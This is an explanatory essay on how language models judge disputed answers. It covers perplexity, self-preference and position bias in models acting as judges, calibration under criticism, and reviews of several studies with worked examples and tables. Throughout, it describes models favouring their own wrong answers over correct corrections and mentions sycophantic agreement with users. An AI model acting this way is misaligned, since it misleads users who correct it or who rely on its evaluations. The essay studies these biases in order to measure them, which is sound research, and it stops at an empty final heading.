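# Low perplexity, self-preference and how language models judge disputed answers

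## What perplexity and self-preference are, and how an answer comes into dispute

Language models tend to give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them, and to rate their own answers above those of other models. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, a quantity from information theory, and call the second tendency self-preference. They have mostly observed both tendencies when one model grades the work of another, but the tendencies may also matter in ordinary conversation, when someone tells a model that it is wrong.

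Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the most known moons, and the model replies, "Jupiter has the most." The user writes back, "Saturn's got the most." The user is right, but the model would have been unlikely to write that sentence itself, partly because it names a different planet and partly because it is more casual than the model's usual prose. The model must now weigh its initial answer against the user's alternative. It may give the initial answer more credit than the evidence warrants, simply because that text is more familiar.

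### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and then draws one. These probabilities are conditional, so "most" is likely after "Jupiter has the" but unlikely at the start of a reply. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would produce exactly that text.

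The product shrinks with every token, so a long text nearly always looks less probable than a short one. Perplexity deals with this by averaging. For a text of N tokens with conditional probabilities p₁ to p_N,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right)$$

or, in words, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which the model was certain of every token. A value of 5 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

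Suppose each word of the exchange is one token, and the model gives the words of "Jupiter has the most" the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, which average 0.28, so the perplexity is about 1.33. If the words of "Saturn's got the most" have probabilities 0.02, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 1.23 and the perplexity is about 3.43. Most of that average comes from the first word, whose negative logarithm is 3.91, and a single surprising token will often dominate a short answer in this way. Averaging also makes the gap look small, even though the model would produce the sentence about Jupiter 45 times as often as the user's sentence about Saturn.

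Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another.

### Why a model's own text has low perplexity

A model draws its tokens from the same probabilities that later go into the formula. An opening word with probability 0.02 starts about one reply in fifty, so improbable tokens are rare in what the model writes. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that as a text sampled from a model grows longer, its log-perplexity (the average inside the exponential) approaches the average entropy of the distributions its tokens were drawn from. Entropy here is the expected negative log-probability of a single draw. In the paper's experiments, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available models, generated texts and scored them, and the log-perplexity stayed close to the average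 entropy. When Llama scored a magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, both had log-perplexity well above the average entropy.

The theorem is less useful in a dispute than it seems. It shows that the perplexity of a model's own long text will be near a typical value, but it doesn't rule out lower perplexity for other text. Mudireddy and colleagues found that passages of *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* that Llama had memorised were more predictable to Llama than text it would typically generate; the *Alice* passage had a perplexity below about 1.08. A four-word answer is also far too short for its perplexity to converge to the typical value.

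In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) measured whether a model's own answers are more predictable to it than answers written by others. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public service where people compare replies from two models. For every model whose token probabilities they could read, its own replies had lower average log-perplexity than the replies of others. The comparison omits GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI did not expose the necessary probabilities.

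### An unexpected claim or an unexpected wording

The perplexity of "Saturn's got the most" may be as high as 3.43 because the model gives Saturn a low probability as the answer, or because it rarely begins a reply with a contraction. Only the first reason is relevant to who is right. Scoring the same claim in the model's own style, "Saturn has the most," helps separate the two. If the model opens with "Saturn" with probability 0.3 and continues as it did for Jupiter, the perplexity is about 1.51, close to that of the initial answer, and the user's phrasing accounts for most of the difference. If the probability of "Saturn" is 0.02, the perplexity is still about 2.96, and the model gives the claim itself a low probability.

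Spelling and register can both make a correct answer improbable. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the correct answer is written "U.S. of A.", "Canada" becomes more probable. They explain this by noting that all the strings with one meaning share a finite amount of probability, so a rare name for the right answer can be less probable than a common name for a wrong one.

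As a remedy, they divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:". This score measures how much the question raises the option's probability. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted strings cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is too little to close the gap of 0.35.

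The language of an answer has a similar effect on judgments, though perplexity accounts for only part of it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) paired an English option with one in another language and made each correct in turn. When the question was in English, the models mostly favoured the English option, whether or not it was correct.

Work on detecting factual errors also has to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes a model's uncertainty over which synonym to use from its uncertainty over which fact to state, and treats the first as noise. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures uncertainty across the groups. Plain averages over tokens, including perplexity, cannot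 make this distinction. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that a model may hesitate between phrasings "while being certain of the answer itself".

### Judges and the order of answers

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers. It can score one answer at a time or rank a whole list, but the closest format to a dispute is pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two answers. Wataoka and colleagues label the answers A and B and read off the probability the judge gives each letter. The score for A is its probability divided by the sum of both, so probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B give A a score of 0.75.

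That score may depend on the answer's position in the prompt. Suppose the judge's own answer scores 0.75 in position A and 0.55 in position B. The average, 0.65, is the better estimate of how the judge rates the answer, and the 0.10 difference between the average and each score is position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges over MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert human verdicts, and measured how far the share of wins for position A differed from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Repeating the same prompt does not expose the bias, since Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time.

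The size of the bias also changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a mild bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which that model's verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above those of others. Even when scores are averaged over both orders of presentation, a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for not separating this from self-preference. Self-preference is called harmful when the judge prefers its own answer although it is wrong or worse than the other.

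In a conversation, the model's initial answer always comes before the alternative. A model that leans towards whatever it read first will therefore seem to favour its own answer, while one that leans towards whatever it read last will look sycophantic, or inclined to agree with a user whether or not the user is right.

### Confidence, and how far it should fall

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to an answer being correct. Researchers can get it from token probabilities or by asking the model to state it. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so 70% of the answers the model gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

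Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, put two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They read its confidence from the raw scores for "a" and "b" when it had to name its choice. They calibrated this confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant that worked best was 3.3, which lowers an unscaled confidence of 95% to about 71%. After scaling, confidence and accuracy still differed by nine percentage points on average. Because both answers are single letters, differences in phrasing don't affect this measure as they do perplexity.

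Gemma then learned what a second model of stated accuracy had answered, and Kumaran and colleagues compared its new confidence with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that updates by Bayes' rule. (The second model did not exist; the experimenters wrote its advice.) In odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{initial correct}\mid\text{advice})}{P(\text{alternative correct}\mid\text{advice})} = \frac{P(\text{initial correct})}{P(\text{alternative correct})}\times\frac{P(\text{advice}\mid\text{initial correct})}{P(\text{advice}\mid\text{alternative correct})}$$

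If a model is 70% confident in one of two answers, its odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. An adviser who is right 80% of the time then backs the other answer. This adviser opposes a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, so the odds fall by a factor of four to 0.58. The model's confidence should drop to about 37%, and it should switch. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%. With two possible answers, an opposing adviser should make the model switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence.

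The multiplication is valid only if the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset, so independence is a little doubtful in their case.

If the model instead starts at 90% on a question where 70% would be calibrated, the same opposing advice lowers its confidence only to 69%, and it keeps its answer. Inflated confidence in the initial answer can therefore lead the model to the wrong conclusion even when it applies Bayes' rule to the advice without error.

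### From predictable text to inflated confidence

The suspicion about disputed answers is that a model's own answers have low perplexity for it, that low perplexity raises the ratings it gives, and that the higher ratings inflate its confidence in a dispute. Measurements by Wataoka and colleagues support the first claim. The evidence on whether low perplexity raises ratings is mixed. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that the summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those human experts rated highest, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still favoured their own outputs when the comparison was limited to text of similarly low perplexity. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence rose when its earlier answer was visible,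 but that answer was a single letter, so its phrasing could hardly have caused the rise.

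## How much models overrate their own answers

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. This depends heavily on the other model. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, compared its own solutions to 500 mathematics problems with those of seven other models. It preferred its own on 86% of the problems when the other model was Mistral 7B, which is much smaller, but on only 16% when it was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The likely reason is that Qwen's solutions were often better than Mistral's and seldom better than GPT-4o's. Early figures for self-preference were too high partly because they counted it as bias when a judge correctly preferred its own answer.

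### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ran these comparisons on questions that a program can mark: the mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of knowledge in many subjects), and the short Python tasks of MBPP+. Their eleven judges were Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 3B to 72B (billions of parameters), four Llama models from Meta (3.2 3B, 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B), and Google's Gemma 2 9B and 27B. Every judge compared its answers with those of the same seven models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

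The prompt did not name the author of either answer. The judge replied with one letter to choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. It saw every pair in both orders, and if it chose a different answer in each order, the comparison counted as a tie.

To find out which preferences were deserved, Chen and colleagues keep only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct on R of these questions and wrong on W of them, and that the judge prefers its own answer on r of the R questions and on w of the W questions. Then

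$$\text{legitimate share}=\frac{r}{r+w}\qquad\qquad\text{harmful rate}=\frac{w}{W}$$

The legitimate share is the proportion of the judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer. The harmful rate is the proportion of its wrong answers that it preferred to a correct one. Chen and colleagues calculate both figures against each of the seven models and average the results.

The legitimate share and the harmful rate can both be high because they have different denominators. For example, a judge might be right on 180 of 200 questions and the other model on the remaining 20. If the judge prefers its own answer on 170 of the 180 and 17 of the 20, the legitimate share is 91% (170 of 187) and the harmful rate is 85%. A judge that always voted for itself would still have a legitimate share of 90%, so the legitimate share is a poor measure of bias when the judge is much stronger than its rivals.

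The two strongest judges came out as follows.

| Judge | Test | Preferred its own answer | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MBPP+ | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MBPP+ | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |

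On MATH500, about 95 to 97% of these judges' votes for themselves were legitimate (the paper's text and appendix differ by about a percentage point). The share was much lower against a strong rival. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own MMLU answer to GPT-4o's, its answer was the correct one only 45% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that the harmful rate tended to rise with a judge's own accuracy on MATH500 and MMLU, and less clearly on MBPP+. The trend has large exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same legitimate share on MATH500, but Qwen backed its wrong answers two and a half times as often. Qwen's 86% is also less reliable than it looks. It averages rates of 100% against five models, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. A weak model is seldom right where Qwen is wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few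 questions.

### Why a well-calibrated model also backs its wrong answers

The harmful rate applies when a user correctly disputes a model's wrong answer. If the model prefers its own wrong answer 73% of the time, most such corrections will fail, at least when the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence.

That doesn't follow from the rate alone. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each and gets eight right. Someone then offers a different answer to every question and gives no reason to trust it. The model's best choice is to keep all ten of its answers, including the two wrong ones, which makes its harmful rate 100%. The rate covers only the questions the model got wrong, which it cannot identify when it makes the choice. A more accurate model has reason to be more confident, so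 some rise in the harmful rate with accuracy is to be expected even without bias.

A judge can read the other answer and check it. Qwen2.5 72B backed its wrong MMLU answers 21% of the time when the correct answer came from GPT-4o and 92% of the time when it came from Mistral 7B. It didn't know who had written either answer, so the difference must have come from the answers or the questions, perhaps from GPT-4o's better explanations or the kind of question that only GPT-4o got right. We can't infer overconfidence from these rates without comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy over all the questions, or self-preference without testing whether the judge favored the wrong answer because it was its own.

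### Scores compared with a panel of other judges

Open-ended answers are harder to assess because no program can determine which of two is better. *Beyond the Surface* uses the combined votes of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as a stand-in for the truth and calls them gold judgments. Its DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the difference between a judge's verdicts on its own answers and the gold judgments.

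The idea rests on a simple model of judging. A judge gives each answer a score, which is the answer's true quality plus any bias towards it. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The probability that the judge prefers its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would have probability σ(δ). Averaged over all questions,

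$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

If the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), a bias of 0.4 raises the probability that the judge picks its own answer from 50% to 60%. If its own answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the probability only from 95.3% to 96.8%. The DBG score is therefore sensitive to bias mainly when the answers are similar in quality.

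On 500 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to an assistant, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases. The panel preferred Qwen's answer in 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama preferred Qwen's answer in 50.0% of the same pairs, so comparing Qwen's judgements with Llama's alone would have suggested self-preference.

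The DBG score also fell steeply with model size. Against the same Llama model, it was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B, and *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models are less biased. The 2.1-point score is hard to interpret because the panel is only roughly right. On 100 instructions, human annotators preferred Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 8B in 63% of cases and the panel did in 66%, and the two agreed on 74 of the 100. Two judges with those overall rates would agree on about 54 by chance.

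A more basic problem with the score of 41.7 is that a judge with no self-preference can score almost as high. The model of judging assumes that a judge's vote reflects the true quality of both answers plus the judge's bias. But a very small model might be unable to tell good answers from bad and vote at random. If the panel prefers that model's answers 10% of the time, random voting picks them 50% of the time, which gives a DBG score of 40 points.

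### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measure the average probability that a judge gives to its own answer when that answer is the worse of the two. This is close to the harmful rate, but it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. They then ask how much probability the judge would have given to an equally bad answer that it had not written.

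The test has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than that of a reference model.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
3. Put one of these answers in place of the judge's own, and ask the judge to compare it with the reference answer.
4. Subtract the probability that the judge gave to the other model's bad answer from the probability it gave to its own.

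If several models qualify, step 4 uses their average. The difference is the surplus the judge's own answer receives. A paired t-test checks whether the mean surplus across all questions is above zero.

In the planets example, the model answered Jupiter and the correct answer is Saturn. Suppose that, as judge, it gives Jupiter a 62% probability against Saturn, and gives Uranus, another model's answer, 43% against Saturn. The judge is plainly bad at this question, since it gives 43% to a wrong answer that isn't its own. Only the remaining 19 points could come from a preference for its own answer.

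Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. The judges were Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Llama models from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answers.

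The AlpacaEval results settle the question about small judges. In each of these rows, a Qwen2.5 model compared an answer by Llama 3.1 70B with one that the panel had judged worse.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability for its own worse answer | Surplus over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
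| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The 0.5B model gave every worse answer about 50%, regardless of its source, so its large DBG score almost certainly comes from an inability to judge. As models grow, they favor their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of the remaining bias is self-preference. This is why *Beyond the Surface* could find that bias falls with size while Chen and colleagues found that it rises. The overall 10.4% also hides this trend. For the 32B model, just over half of the measured self-preference remains after the control.

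On questions with checkable answers, the rows differ more.

| Judge | Test | Questions | Own bad answer | Other models' bad answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 123 | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
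| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges had a surplus of zero or less, and only Qwen2.5 32B and 72B had a significant surplus. On MMLU, seven of the eleven had a significant surplus. Strong judges are seldom wrong, so their results rest on few questions. Qwen2.5 72B's MATH500 result rests on only 20, which is very few to draw a conclusion from. Its MMLU result is firmer than you would expect from 50 questions, because its surplus was positive against all seven reference models, from 9.5 points against Gemma 2 2B to 33.6 against Phi-3.5. Llama 3.3 70B had a positive surplus against six of the seven.

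GPT-4 may have no self-preference on XSUM, a set of news summaries, but its surplus of −22.8 points is not good evidence that it underrates its own summaries. The control summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. The matching ensures only that each summary lost to the same reference summary according to GPT-5, which supplied the gold labels. A summary can lose narrowly or badly, and if the newer models' summaries lost more narrowly than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to give them more credit than its own. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out such differences, especially where quality is a matter of opinion.

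### Believing an answer and preferring one's own

A judge can show a positive surplus without preferring its own text. In the example, the judge answered Jupiter because it believes Jupiter has the most moons, so it will rate Jupiter above Uranus no matter who proposes either. To separate belief in a claim from preference for one's own text, the control should use an answer from another model that also said Jupiter.

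Roytburg and colleagues ran this variant too. They kept only control answers that had made the same mistake as the judge, so the wording and reasoning differed but the final answer did not. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the surplus of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, with a standard error of 2.5. Part of its surplus apparently came from believing the answer, and part from preferring its own version of it. The surplus of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 4.4 points to 13.5. In a third variant, which took controls only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, Llama's surplus was 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.2, indistinguishable from zero. Roytburg and colleagues consider the variants consistent with one another. That seems fair for Qwen2.5 72B, but the figure for Llama depends a good deal on which controls are used.

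Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues can both be right, since they measure different things. The harmful rate measures how often a judge's wrong answer beats a correct one, whatever the cause. The control isolates the effect of the answer being the judge's own. A model that got a question wrong is often poor at judging that question, and it will credit many wrong answers, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues found a sign of this. On questions they had got wrong, judges were about as unsure when comparing another model's answer as when comparing their own, and the two uncertainties had a correlation of 0.85.

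A user who corrects a wrong answer from Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU has to overcome the 62% probability that the model gives that answer. If the model judged its own answer as it would someone else's, the probability would be about 43%. Self-preference of this size could decide many close disputes, but without it the model would still give considerable credit to a wrong answer.

### Criteria that a program can check

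The judges so far were models from 2023 to 2025, most of them open and fairly small. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests twelve newer ones: Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Qwen 3 4B, 30B and 235B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge looks at one answer at a time and decides whether it meets a single criterion from a list, called a rubric.

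Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test. The paper used 177 problems with 5,685 tests, all from after 4 January 2025 to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

The measure is again a comparison between a judge's own answers and those of others. Of the criteria that a model's answers failed, how many did the judge mark as passed? The paper divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families:

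$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge marks as passed}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, because judges may favour those too. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, by far the highest, but the size of that ratio is easier to interpret alongside the figures used to calculate it.

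| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1 |
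| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed 38% of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is more than ten times higher because it almost never passed an unrelated model's failures. Of the twelve judges, GPT-5 also had the widest gap between the two pass rates, at 36 points, so the finding about it does not come only from dividing by a small number.

A stronger model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, and their remaining bugs are likely to be subtle, whereas a weak model's program may be obviously broken. To check this, the paper first sorts programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them and compares only programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio is then between about 7 and 15 in most bands, though in one band of easier programs GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. The paper then compares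 GPT-5 with one rival at a time on tests that both failed. The ratio is 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (209 tests) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (247 tests).

These are much lower than 20 in the case of Claude, but still far above 1. The confidence intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for the comparison with Claude) and probably still too narrow, because they treat every test as separate evidence although one faulty program can fail many tests at once. GPT-5 may also misread a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it judges it, which would again be a case of believing the answer. The tests that both models failed do not rule this out, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

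Most other ratios are close to 1. On IFEval they run from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two are significantly above 1. GPT-5 has the highest, but its ratio is based on seven errors on 32 failed criteria, and the interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Some low ratios are also weak evidence. Gemma 3 4B marked 99% of its own IFEval failures as passed and 96% of other models' failures. Because the rate for other models was already so high, the ratio could hardly have risen above 1.04, however much Gemma favoured itself.

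The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of the criteria concern things like tone that no program can check, so the reference is a majority vote of five large models. The ratios run from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Because the five voting models include a relative of every judge, the reference partly reflects the judges' preferences, which tends to hide them. With each judge's own family left out of the vote, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5.

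The paper also compares several ways of judging IFEval answers, using only the nine open models because of the cost of including GPT-5 and the two Claude models. Self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side than when it checked one answer against a rubric or gave it a score. The paper suggests that a judge can more easily pick out and favour its own answer in a direct comparison. A dispute most resembles the side-by-side format, so the mild ratios on IFEval may understate self-preference in a conversation.

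## Whether low perplexity explains the higher ratings

After Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the credit that judges give to any wrong answer, Qwen2.5 72B still gave its own wrong answers 19 or 20 points more than other models'. Nobody told the judge who wrote each answer, so something in the text must have made the difference. Low perplexity is an obvious candidate, because a model's own text is predictable to it. If low perplexity is the cause, judges should favour predictable text whoever wrote it, and stop favouring their own answers when both answers are equally predictable.

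### Predictable text gets higher ratings

The early evidence comes from a study of news summaries by Stureborg and colleagues. They used SummEval, a collection of 100 articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which experts had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They had GPT-4 rate the summaries too, then grouped the summaries by rating and calculated each group's average perplexity. SummEval is older than GPT-4, so GPT-4 cannot have been favouring its own summaries.

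The table gives the average perplexities for two of the four qualities.

| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Fluency, GPT-4 | Fluency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.45 | 7.71 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.92 | 6.96 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.48 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.01 | 6.39 |

Experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to predictable summaries. Average perplexity is 0.44 lower for summaries the experts rated 5 for coherence than for those they rated 2, while the difference for GPT-4's ratings is 2.81. For fluency, the differences are nearly equal, at 1.32 for the experts and 1.44 for GPT-4, which makes sense because awkward sentences are less predictable. GPT-4 differs from the experts mainly on qualities where predictable wording should matter less.

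GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the original article. Articles whose summaries it rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.51, against 8.32 for those whose summaries it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the averages were nearly equal, at 7.63 and 7.67. Predictable articles probably lead to predictable summaries, so this may be an indirect effect of the same bias. Stureborg and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they took all these perplexities from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The results therefore show that GPT-4 favoured text that was predictable to a related model, not necessarily to GPT-4 itself.

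*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) also looks for this tendency in data-to-text, where a system turns structured data into English sentences (2,846 examples), and in grammatical error correction (4,221 examples). The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. For each text, the researchers calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and the judge's score minus the human score, with both scores on a common scale. They measured bias as the rank correlation between these two quantities. It is positive if the judge overrates probable texts and underrates improbable ones, as when a judge gives 3 out of 5 for data coverage to a correct but oddly ordered sentence and 5 out of 5 to a smoother one.

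The rank correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.38 on data-to-text and 0.43 on grammar correction, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. On data-to-text, both models had a higher correlation for data coverage (0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 for Llama 2 13B) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20), much as GPT-4 had been closer to the experts on fluency than on coherence. A rank correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in ranks, so the bias is moderate at most.

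The measure has two weaknesses. Ohi and colleagues could not read GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they used Llama 2's instead. They also did not average the likelihood per token, so longer texts get lower likelihoods. Because a sentence that covers all the data is usually longer than one that leaves some out, part of the correlation may come from judges giving too little credit for completeness.

### From predictable text to self-preference

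Ohi and colleagues suggested that this bias might explain why judges favour their own answers, but they did not test it. Wataoka and colleagues did. They first needed a measure of self-preference that allows for differences in quality, and they borrowed one from research on fair classifiers, a criterion called equal opportunity. A classifier that approves loans meets the criterion if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group. In the case of a judge, the groups are its own answers and other models' answers, and the votes of people on Chatbot Arena stand in for the truth. A fair judge should agree with the voters as often when they prefer its own answer as when they prefer the other one. The bias is the gap between the two rates:

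$$\text{bias}=P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{voters pick own})-P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{voters pick other})$$

When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them on 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (0.945). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed on only 118 of 278 (0.425). The difference of 0.520 is the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, two open chat models from 2023, also had a clear bias toward their own answers. Three other open models from that year had negative scores, meaning they slightly underrated their own answers.

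Even a judge with no bias could score above 0.520, because voters make mistakes and GPT-4's answers were usually the better ones. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs and that voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They will prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs, 855 of them correctly, and the other answer in 140 pairs, only 45 of them correctly. A judge that always picks the better answer then agrees with the voters on 855 of the 860 pairs and on 45 of the 140. Its score is the difference between these two rates, 0.99 minus 0.32, or 0.67.

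These invented numbers are close to the real ones. Across all 2,238 pairs, voters preferred GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 90% of the time. GPT-4 may well have favoured itself, but the metric cannot distinguish self-preference from the voters' mistakes.

### Comparing answers of equal perplexity

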